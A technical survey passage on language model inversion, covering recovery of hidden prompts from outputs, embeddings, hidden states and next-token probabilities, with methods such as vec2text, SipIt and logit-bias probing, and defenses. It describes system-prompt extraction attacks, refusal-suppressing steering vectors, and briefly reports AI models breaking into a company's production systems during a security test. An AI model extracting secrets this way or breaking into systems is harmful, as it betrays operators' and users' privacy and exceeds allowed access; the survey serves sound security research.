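# Running a language model backwards: recovering or finding the prompts that lead to a given output

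## What it means to invert a language model

A language model is a program that continues or replies to a piece of text, called the prompt. Language model inversion is the attempt to work back from an output to a prompt that could have led to it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set out the problem under that name in *Language Model Inversion*. Researchers want to invert models for three purposes: to uncover prompts that someone has hidden, to trace a reported output to its source, and to find, before a developer releases a model, the prompts that would make it misbehave. A method that works well for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

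### From prompt to output

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. To write a reply, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, given a prompt x is therefore a product:

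p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute this forward distribution for any prompt and output. There is no comparable formula for going from an output back to prompts, and GPT-2 alone allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, too many to try them all. The target model is the model someone wants to invert, and an inverse model is any procedure that proposes prompts for the target model's outputs.

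Apart from size, inversion is difficult because different prompts can produce the same output. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "Bogota". The prompt may have been a question about the capital of Colombia, a crossword clue or a request to repeat the word, and the output alone isn't enough to determine which. One prompt can also produce many replies, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, a prompt gives the same reply every time. The inverse of a text is therefore a distribution over prompts, and no function that returns a single prompt can be right in general.

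The spread of that distribution depends on how much of the output is visible. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested a search algorithm on a small model of 33 million parameters, given random prompts of one to ten tokens. With the complete logits for a single output token, the search found the original prompt 79.5% of the time. With 25 tokens of output text and no logits, it found the prompt 3.6% of the time. Different prompts almost always produce different logits, so in practice only one prompt matches the logits, whereas many prompts can produce the same text.

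### What the inverse should return

Exact recovery means reproducing the prompt that someone used, token for token. A correct answer always exists, even when the output does not contain enough information to determine it.

A second goal is to find the prompt x that makes a given output y most likely, written argmax p(y|x). This doesn't require an original prompt, so it makes sense even for a sentence that the target model has never produced. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation, the task of finding prompts that bring out a chosen output, in this way. The paper also shows a flaw in this goal, which is that a prompt can succeed by asking the model to repeat the output. To get "over the lazy dog", one can start the familiar sentence about the quick brown fox or ask the model to repeat the phrase. Both work well,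 and some of the models trained to write such prompts settled mostly on repetition. Asking a model to repeat an offensive sentence makes that sentence likely, but it tells a developer very little about the model.

The best-scoring prompt can also be gibberish that no user would type. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 replies from a known prompt, searched for the prompt that made those replies most likely, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the same replies. They compared prompts by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts give identical distributions over replies and grows as the distributions differ more. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 proposed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. When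 the search started from GPT-4's guess, its result had a lower divergence than the guess on about 92% of 100 test prompts.

A looser version of this goal, functional recovery, accepts any prompt that makes the target give the same or a similar output. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) defines inversion this way, as finding any prompt whose reply falls within a chosen tolerance of y.

The third goal is the posterior, the probability of each prompt given the output. Bayes' rule supplies it:

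p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of each prompt before anyone has seen an output, and p(y) is the sum of p(y|x) p(x) over all prompts. Since p(y) is the same for every x, people usually write p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x). *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gibberish to the missing factor p(x), because a search on p(y|x) alone does not favor sentences over nonsense. In one of its tests, the answer was "Roger Federer" and the original question asked who held the most Wimbledon singles titles. A sampler that included the prior produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which is clumsy and differs from the original question but is something a person might type.

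However, the readable prompts from this sampler made the answer somewhat less likely than the original questions did, and Melamed and colleagues found that penalizing unnatural wording did not bring their optimized prompts any closer to the originals in function. Both results should be expected, since the prior changes what the search optimizes.

The same rule applies to a class of outputs. Let S be the set of replies that show some behavior, such as containing a slur. Then p(S|x) is the total probability of those replies after prompt x, and p(x|S) ∝ p(S|x) p(x). *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavior posterior over complete transcripts. If the prompts come from a second model that imitates users, samples from that posterior show which prompts lead to the behavior.

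### A worked example

Suppose the prompts a model receives fall into three groups, and every prompt within a group is equally likely to produce some unwanted behavior. Ordinary prompts (A) almost never produce it, unusual prompts (B) produce it one time in a thousand, and odd prompts (C), which hardly anyone writes, produce it half the time.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Behavior rate | Share × rate | Posterior |
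|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.00000990 | 39.8% |
| B, unusual | 0.00999 | 0.001 | 0.00000999 | 40.1% |
| C, odd | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00000500 | 20.1% |
| All | 1 | | 0.00002489 | 100% |

The behavior turns up about 2.5 times in 100,000 replies. About 40% of those occurrences follow an ordinary prompt (A), 40% an unusual one (B) and 20% an odd one (C). The argmax returns only C, because 0.5 is the largest number in the rate column. A developer who therefore blocked every odd prompt would bring the rate down from 2.5 to about 2.0 in 100,000. Picking the most probable group under the posterior would not help much either, because it returns B by a small margin and leaves out A. Only the full distribution shows that ordinary prompts account for about as many occurrences as unusual ones.

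The answer depends heavily on the prior. Suppose people who try to break the model arrive, and group C grows a hundredfold to one prompt in a thousand, with A shrinking to make room. C then accounts for 96% of occurrences, even though the model has not changed. A posterior over prompts therefore always depends on both the model and a population of users. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take their prior from a language model's estimate of how likely a question is, which is convenient but may not match what people actually send.

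Several outputs from one hidden prompt can identify it far better than a single output can. If someone runs an unknown prompt twice and sees the behavior both times, the calculation squares each candidate's rate of producing the behavior, and the posterior probability of C rises from 20% to 99.6%. *BayesPO* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to search for good instructions, multiplying a prior over prompts by the probability of the right answer on each of several examples.

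### Which goal each use needs

Companies that build products on a language model usually place their own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's text and keep them secret. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish stealing system prompts from stealing users' prompts, which may contain private details. They describe a model split across several computers, where the owner of the last one sees the reply but not the question. Both kinds of attacker want the exact prompt or at least a faithful paraphrase, since a gibberish prompt that produces the same output would not reveal the secret. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) include accountability as well as security among the reasons to study the problem. By using next-token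 probabilities from several steps of a reply, they raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60% in one case.

Tracing starts when someone publishes an offensive text and says that a certain company's model wrote it. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) argues that the company can defend itself only by reconstructing the input or proving that none exists. With random sampling, the company usually can't prove that no input exists, because the model gives every token some probability, so every text has some chance of following every prompt unless the software cuts off the unlikely tokens. Under greedy decoding, it makes sense to ask whether any prompt produces the text. Otherwise the company has to argue about how likely the text was, and under which prompts.

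A failed search is hard to interpret because the input may not exist, it may have a different length from the one tried, or the search may have missed it. In the 2025 paper, Skapars and colleagues report that their algorithm finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, and they suggest that a failure therefore gives 90% confidence that any input has some other length. This leaves out the prior probability that the input has four tokens. An investigator who was 90% sure of that length before the search should still be about 47% sure of it after the search fails.

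Before a model is released, there may be no original prompt to recover. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, Pfau and colleagues (2023) started from a problematic string and used a model that predicts tokens from right to left to sample text likely to come before it. Working backwards helps because users will call a released model far more often, and with more varied prompts, than its testers did, so a behavior too rare to show up in testing can still appear later. Xun and colleagues point to OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. When a single occurrence can do that much harm, even the argmax is useful, because it can show that the behavior is possible. Predicting which users will run into it, and how, requires the posterior.

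### Where an inverse model comes from

The simplest inverse model is the target model itself. One can ask it what prompt would have led to a given text, or feed the text back in. Ye and colleagues tried the second method with GPT-2 on 2,000 instructions, and the results scored 4.75 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. GPT-2 is an old model that continues text rather than following instructions, so this score is weak evidence of what a current model could do if asked.

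Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, gives a more specialized inverse. Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained a copy of their target, a small Llama model from Meta, on question-and-answer pairs with the token order reversed. The copy reads an answer backwards and then writes a question from last word to first. The term "self-inversion" covers both this approach and prompting the target directly.

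One can also train a separate model on the target's outputs. Morris and colleagues adapted T5, an older Google model, to turn next-token probabilities into prompts, while Suhail and colleagues started from random parameters and trained mostly on text that the target had generated. Ye and colleagues' main method combines a small new component with the target itself. The component is trained to translate outputs into internal vectors, and the unmodified target generates the prompt from them. Search algorithms such as the one in *GPT, But Backwards* need no trained inverse, but they start over for every output.

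The case for self-inversion follows from Bayes' rule, which makes p(x|y) proportional to p(y|x)p(x). The target can score any output given a prompt, and it can score the prompt as text, so it supplies both p(y|x) and a version of p(x). However, it has no fast way to sample prompts in proportion to the product of the two. A trained inverse is fast, but it learns p(x|y) from a collection of prompt-output pairs and inherits that collection's prior. Li and colleagues try to combine the speed of a trained inverse with the target's prior, using a training objective whose optimum, at one setting, is the target's own posterior.

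### How to score a proposed prompt

Exact match is the share of cases in which the proposed prompt matches the original token for token. Token F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of proposed tokens that occur in the original with the share of original tokens that occur in the proposal, regardless of order. BLEU counts short runs of words that the two texts have in common, so order matters. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, called embeddings, that a separate model computes from the two texts. It can be high for a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

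These measures can disagree widely. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverse of the chat version of Llama 2 on sampled text alone, the prompts it recovered scored 90.2 on embedding similarity, 65.1 on token F1 and about 26 on BLEU, and none matched the original exactly. The 90.2 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5, when shown a few examples, produced guesses that scored 77.9 on similarity with a BLEU score of only 4.

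Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.77 and a token F1 of 63.64 on the same prompts. A perfectly recovered prompt scores 100 on token F1, so the average token F1 cannot be lower than the percentage of prompts recovered exactly. Their exact-match score must therefore measure something looser, probably the share of tokens in the right position, and it cannot be compared directly with the exact-recovery rates in other papers.

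All of these need the original prompt. When there is none, log p(y|x) measures how likely the output y is given a proposed prompt x. It is the sum of the log probabilities of the output's tokens, and values closer to zero are better. A tester who cannot see probabilities can instead run a closed-loop test, which gives the proposed prompt to the target model and compares the new reply with the original one. Suhail and colleagues did this for every method they compared, and the results depended on the measure. A genetic search, which recombines candidate prompts and keeps the best, scored 0.26 on token F1 against the original prompts, while their own method scored 63.64. On the embedding similarity of the replies, the two were nearly level, at 88.81 and 88.08.

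A closed-loop test also favors some prompts over others, which matters before release. Gibberish passes if it produces the right reply, and so does a request to repeat the text. In the worked example, an odd prompt from group C passes half the time, while an ordinary prompt from group A, which accounts for 40% of all occurrences, passes once in 100,000 times.

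## Recovering the input from embeddings and hidden states

Companies that let people search documents by meaning usually store an embedding of each passage, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers computed by a model called an encoder. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the search program embeds the query and finds the stored vectors closest to it. Some companies keep the text and send only the vectors to an outside database service, assuming that nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

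### Vec2text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption fails for short texts. Their method, vec2text, came from the same Cornell group as *Language Model Inversion*. The attacker holds an embedding e and can send any text to the encoder φ that computed it, but cannot see inside the encoder. The goal is to find the text whose embedding points in the same direction as e:

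x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Two different texts hardly ever share an embedding, so an attacker can treat a cosine similarity of exactly 1 between the guess's embedding and the target embedding as proof that the guess is right. An attacker who has only a sampled reply can't check a guess this way.

There are far too many texts to try them all, so vec2text learns where to look:

1. A first model, adapted from T5, reads e and writes a guess. T5 expects a sequence of word vectors, so a small network first expands e into 16 vectors.
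2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives a second vector ê.
3. Another T5 model, the corrector, reads e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times.

The best results came from beam search, which keeps several guesses at once. In each round, the corrector proposes several revisions of every guess, and the program keeps the ones whose embeddings are closest to e. Morris and colleagues trained one version on five million Wikipedia passages for GTR-base, an open encoder from Google, and two more on web passages for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Embedding five million passages through OpenAI's service cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

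| Encoder | Average length in tokens | Exact recovery, first guess | Exact recovery, 50 rounds with beam search | Token F1, 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 92.0% | 99 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 | 0% | 60.9% | 96 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 | 0.6% | 8.0% | 84 |

Nearly all of the method's accuracy comes from the correction loop. For GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right. Correcting a single guess over 50 rounds recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly, and beam search raised this to 92%.

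Vec2text's accuracy drops sharply on longer texts. At 81 tokens it still found most of the words but seldom the exact text. The average cosine was 0.99 in all three rows of the table, so a near-perfect cosine is weak evidence that the wording is right. Specifying 81 tokens from T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 takes about 1,200 bits, while the 1,536 numbers in an OpenAI embedding hold about 49,000 bits at 32 bits each. The search is therefore a likelier bottleneck than the size of the vector.

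Like any trained inverse, Vec2text also learns a prior from its training text. Morris and colleagues found that the GTR-base version exactly recovered 26% of hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, compared with 92% of Wikipedia passages of the same length. The lower figure offers little reassurance about privacy, because the method still recovered 89% of the patients' full names. These were invented names that other researchers had inserted into the anonymized notes.

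In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), Seputis, Li and colleagues reproduced the main results and found the same sensitivity to length. They also recovered some of the passwords in a leaked list from their embeddings, which is surprising because embeddings are supposed to capture meaning.

There is no sign that newer encoders are safer. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each of five categories. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, ignoring capitalization. For the older GTR-base, the same attack recovered 11.1% and 14.8%. These rates are well below 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes used only five rounds of correction, no beam search and different training text, so the gap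 is weak evidence about the encoders. Health questions may have been easier to recover because many share a form, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease.

### Inversion without training for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with ZSinvert, which uses an ordinary language model to propose words and the encoder to score them. The language model starts from the instruction "tell me a story". At each position it suggests the 30 most likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts, and the program keeps the 30 extensions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. This produces a rough draft, and a second search then starts from an instruction to write a sentence similar to it.

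Texts with close embeddings can still use different words, so ZSinvert has a third stage, in which a correction model predicts the original text from the candidates without seeing the target embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained this model once, on candidates for 400 documents and a single encoder, and it improved the results for the three other encoders they tried. On GTR-base, it raised token F1 from 32 to 54, even though cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. ZSinvert alternates between the second and third stages nine times, which takes about 90 seconds per text.

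ZSinvert is less accurate than vec2text is on the encoders vec2text was built for. For texts of 32 tokens, ZSinvert's token F1 was between 50 and 60 on all four encoders, compared with 96 to 99 for vec2text. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker usually wants the secret and doesn't need the exact wording. From the embedding of an email congratulating someone on a promotion to MD, ZSinvert produced a garbled string that still contained "congratulations", "promotion" and "MD". They report that more than 80% of reconstructed emails leaked information, but they used a lenient test, which asked GPT-4 whether the reconstruction revealed *any* information about the original.

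ZSinvert also needs fewer encoder queries than Vec2text when the attacker has only a few texts to invert. The settings above imply about 28,000 queries per search and ten searches per text, or about 280,000 queries per text. Vec2text needs roughly ten million queries for training, five million for the passages and five million for the first model's guesses, but it needs them only once. After a few dozen texts, Vec2text needs fewer queries in total.

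*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two other ways to avoid training on the victim's encoder. ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator for the attacker's own encoder, then learns a linear map from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. Zero2Text (2026) has a language model generate candidate sentences and updates a similar map as it goes. Every attack the paper compares requires either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

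Adding random noise to the stored vectors is a partial defense. In tests by Morris and colleagues, noise at a scale of 0.01 cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value but made search results only about 2% worse. However, ZSinvert still works at that noise level.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

An encoder reduces a text to one vector, while a language model computes a vector at every token position in every layer. These hidden states can be sent to another machine. In split inference, for example, a phone runs the first few layers of a model and sends the hidden states, but not the prompt, to a server that runs the rest.

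Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result was not obvious, because some parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalization, for instance, rescales vectors so that two inputs differing only in overall size come out almost identical.

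The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the type that predicts each token from the ones before it, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It has three further assumptions. The model's components must be real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal their Taylor series. The initial parameters must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, any two different prompts s and s′ have different final-layer states r at their last token:

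s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where θ stands for the trained parameters.

The proof turns the question around. It fixes two prompts and asks which parameters would make them collide, using the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Since the model is real-analytic, so is h, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The function θ² − 2, for example, is zero at just two points on the number line. A single set of parameters that separates the two prompts rules out "zero everywhere", and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. For prompts that differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network, which leaves the final state as that token's vector plus a vector for its position. For prompts that differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy the first differing token into the last position.

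Randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of landing in a set with zero volume. This holds for all pairs of prompts together because there are only finitely many pairs. Training preserves this result because, except on another set of zero volume, a gradient step can stretch and bend the parameter space but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without.

The theorem holds with probability one over real-valued parameters, but computers can represent only a finite set of parameter values. That set has no volume, so the theorem does not strictly cover any model that runs on a computer. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) adds that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training updates, and developers routinely use both to train large models.

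Collisions, where two prompts share a hidden state, must exist in practice because there are more possible prompts than states. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries almost 17 bits, so there are already more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and the model accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. Nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, though, and the practical question is whether anyone would ever come across a collision.

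So far, nobody has found two prompts that produce the same hidden state at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, about five billion pairs for each model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each and compared the results. They found no collisions there either, though the test covered 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B.

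Rounding hidden states can cause collisions. Von Strauss found none in Llama-3 and Qwen models when rounding the states to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit *weights*. These results are compatible because rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, whereas rounding the states can directly merge two that were close together. Von Strauss also found that the hidden states of the prompts that are hardest to tell apart get closer together as the prompts get longer.

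### SipIt, one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits the hidden states, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues find it with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at *every* position of the prompt.

SipIt uses the fact that the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. At the first position, it runs the model on a single token from the vocabulary and compares the resulting state with the observed one. If they match to within a small tolerance, it has found the first token; otherwise it tries another. It then keeps the first token fixed and tries candidates for the second, and so on to the end of the prompt. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, this takes at most T × |V| trials. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 requires about a million trials at worst,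 while there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

SipIt uses the gradient of the mismatch to decide which tokens to try first, which makes it much faster. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each (90 sentences and ten sequences of random tokens), it recovered every prompt from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took 65 minutes. An earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts recovered none.

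The algorithm tolerates an error in the hidden state of less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 50 prompts of ten tokens. SipIt again recovered every prompt, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Recovering the prompt from the last hidden state alone is much harder, because the first token can't be confirmed before guessing the second. The theorem implies that this state also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained a second network to reconstruct prompts from the last state, limiting training to about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For small Llama and Qwen models, the network recovered about 35% of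 the tokens in 16-token texts and between 5% and 6% in 512-token texts. At the longer length, recovery from Badger's smaller models was about as accurate before those models had any training as after they had learned to predict the next token.

Badger concludes that language models keep relatively little of their input in this state. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that little of the input is easy to extract, because the second network produced its answer in one attempt, without running it through the model and correcting it. Vec2text's first guess, made under the same restriction, was almost never exactly right either.

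### Searching with gradients

Another way to invert hidden states is to optimize a continuous vector and then convert it to a token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, feed GPT-2 Small a vector in place of the unknown token and adjust it by gradient descent until the final-layer state matches the observed one. They then look up the nearest real tokens, test them in order of distance, and accept the first that reproduces the state. If none does, they take the nearest token and go on to the next position.

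This gradient search recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough gradient search recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token.

The most frequent failures were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common words occupying a crowded region of embedding space, where a tiny error is enough to pick a neighbor, and they suggest that names, numbers and passwords are easier to recover. The explanation is plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because common words occur so often that they would lead a list of failures even if every token were equally hard to recover. A wrong token also changes the states at all later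 positions, so many of the 542 wrong tokens, which came from roughly 150 prompts, were probably consequences of an earlier mistake.

The study found that failures are easy to detect. When the recovered tokens are right, running them through the model reproduces the observed states almost perfectly. Once a token is wrong, the accumulated error is about ten billion times larger. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovered prompt is correct without seeing the original.

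### Protecting split inference

These attacks threaten anyone who sends hidden states to an untrusted server. Senders can alter the states slightly as a defense, but *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) proves that small deterministic changes remove no information, because they can be undone. In the paper's tests, such changes reduced the accuracy of the attacker used in training to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

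Their own defense passes each state through a much smaller vector, which discards some information. It reduced the recovery of sensitive words by 15–35% and added less than 9% to the running time. The drawback is that predicting the next word requires some of the discarded information. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) instead pools the vectors of every four tokens and adds noise. A zero-shot inversion attack then recovered almost none of the wording, though an attacker who trains on pooled vectors might do better.

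### Vectors that no prompt produces

Injectivity means that each hidden state comes from at most one prompt. It doesn't imply surjectivity, which would mean that every vector comes from some prompt. Most vectors don't come from any prompt, because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length and a continuum of possible vectors.

This matters for activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. They often compute the vector by averaging the states for prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average for prompts that do not. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same state as steering does. The argument follows the injectivity proof, with h now measuring the distance between a steered state and the ordinary state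 of some other prompt. Even if someone chooses the steering vector to make the two states match at one position, they almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, using one steering vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. They ran SipIt on the states for ten prompts per vector. It recovered the prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it found no match even for the first token, for any prompt in any model. This is strong evidence that no prompt produces these steered states, because the state at the first position depends on a single token, so trying the whole vocabulary there covers every possible prompt. When they made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

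A second test allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of steered replies before a question and measured how close the model's states came to the steered ones. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often behaved as if it had been steered, yet its states were *further* from the steered states than with no examples. A prompt can produce much the same behavior through different internal states, so functional recovery can succeed where exact recovery of the internal state is impossible. Steering a model into some behavior therefore does not show whether a prompt could also cause it. The theorem also does not rule out that a prompt could come close enough to a steered state to have the same effect.

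We can infer even less about sampled text from injectivity. Two prompts can have different hidden states and still lead to the same reply, as the "Bogota" prompts do. The probabilities behind a reply preserve much more information about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that under mild conditions, only one system prompt perfectly fits a model's full distribution of replies. This makes next-token probabilities promising for recovering a prompt when the hidden states are unavailable.

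## Recovering the prompt from next-token probabilities

Someone who uses a language model over the internet doesn't see its hidden states, but some companies return next-token probabilities along with the text. A question about the capital of Colombia and a crossword clue can both lead to "Bogota", but the less likely tokens may differ. After the question, the second most likely token might be "The", because many answers begin that way, whereas after the clue the next most likely tokens might be other six-letter cities.

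Morris and colleagues measured how long a word continues to affect next-token probabilities later in a text. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they had GPT-4 replace one word of the first sentence with a synonym, then compared the next-token distributions for the two versions at different distances from the change. KL divergence can fall to zero with distance, because it depends mostly on the most likely tokens. However, when each probability was stored in 16 bits, the two distributions still differed in some bits, and much of the remaining information was in the very unlikely tokens. This shows that a trace of the word survives, though an inverse model still has to learn to decode it.

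### From one vector to a prompt

Logit-to-text, the method Morris and colleagues built, uses T5 to recover a prompt from next-token probabilities. The target model, Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each output is a vector of 32,000 probabilities. The program takes their logarithms and splits the vector into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, padding the last piece with zeros. A small network converts each piece into a vector the same size as those T5 uses for words. T5's encoder then processes the 42 vectors as if they were words in a sentence, and its decoder writes a prompt. Compressing all 32,000 numbers into a single word-sized vector would have been simpler but would have lost information.

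They collected 2.33 million prompts from about a dozen public datasets, which included real chats, instructions written by language models and requests for image generators. They ran the target model on each prompt and trained T5 to predict the prompt, up to 64 tokens long, from the resulting vector. On prompts held out from training, the inverse for the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 59 on BLEU and 78 on token F1, and recovered 27% of prompts exactly. A version optimized for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained further to hold conversations, recovered 23% exactly.

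The errors show how much the inverse relies on its prior. One hidden prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverse returned a question about whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize in the year it came out. The probabilities did not distinguish between the two titles, so the inverse recovered the form of the question and filled in a plausible book. When the secret is a name or a number, the danger is therefore lower than a token F1 of 78 suggests.

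A much simpler attack is to ask the model for its prompt. Morris and colleagues tried 20 such requests, and on the basic Llama 2 the best one recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly, more than the trained inverse did. But they picked that request after seeing the test results, and the average request recovered only 5.4%. On Llama 2 Chat, no request recovered any prompt exactly. A trained inverse is therefore most useful against models that developers have taught not to repeat their instructions.

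The inverse model also has to match its target closely. When Morris and colleagues applied the one trained for the 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 13-billion-parameter version, token F1 fell from 76 to 44.

### Rebuilding hidden probabilities

Many interfaces return only the reply, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. An attacker can still rebuild the full probability vector if the interface offers greedy decoding and logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a chosen token's logit. Customers use logit bias to encourage or ban particular words.

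Suppose that t is the most likely token and i is some other token. If the attacker adds a bias b to the logit of i, the model will output i instead of t as soon as b exceeds the gap between their logits. The smallest bias that works therefore measures the gap:

b = ℓₜ − ℓᵢ = log pₜ − log pᵢ

The attacker finds this value by binary search. If a bias of 8 changes the output and a bias of 4 does not, the attacker tries 6 next. Repeating the search for every token gives all the gaps, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the gaps determine each probability. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens and 16 bits of precision, recovering one vector takes about 32,000 × 16 = 512,000 queries.

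Morris and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of Llama 2. The search produced a useful vector in fewer queries than estimating the probabilities from repeated randomly sampled replies, because unlikely tokens rarely appear in a sample.

### Compressing the output without loss

Nazir and colleagues showed that most of the half a million queries for one vector of probabilities are unnecessary, because a few thousand probabilities determine all the others. Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), needs fewer queries per vector, so it can collect probabilities from many steps of the reply.

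The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state h, a vector of D numbers, by a fixed matrix W with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The result is the vector of logits, ℓ = Wh. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same D numbers, so the logits can vary in at most D independent directions, however large the vocabulary is. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, D is 4,096 and V is 32,000.

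The interface returns log probabilities instead of logits. To get these, the model subtracts the same constant from every logit so that the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting one token's log probability from another's cancels the constant:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Each such difference is a linear equation in h. With D independent equations, an attacker who knew W could solve for h.

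A toy model has a hidden state of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and four tokens whose logits are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 0. Subtracting the fourth token's log probability from the first's gives h₁, and subtracting it from the second's gives h₂. The third token's probability adds no information, because the other three determine it.

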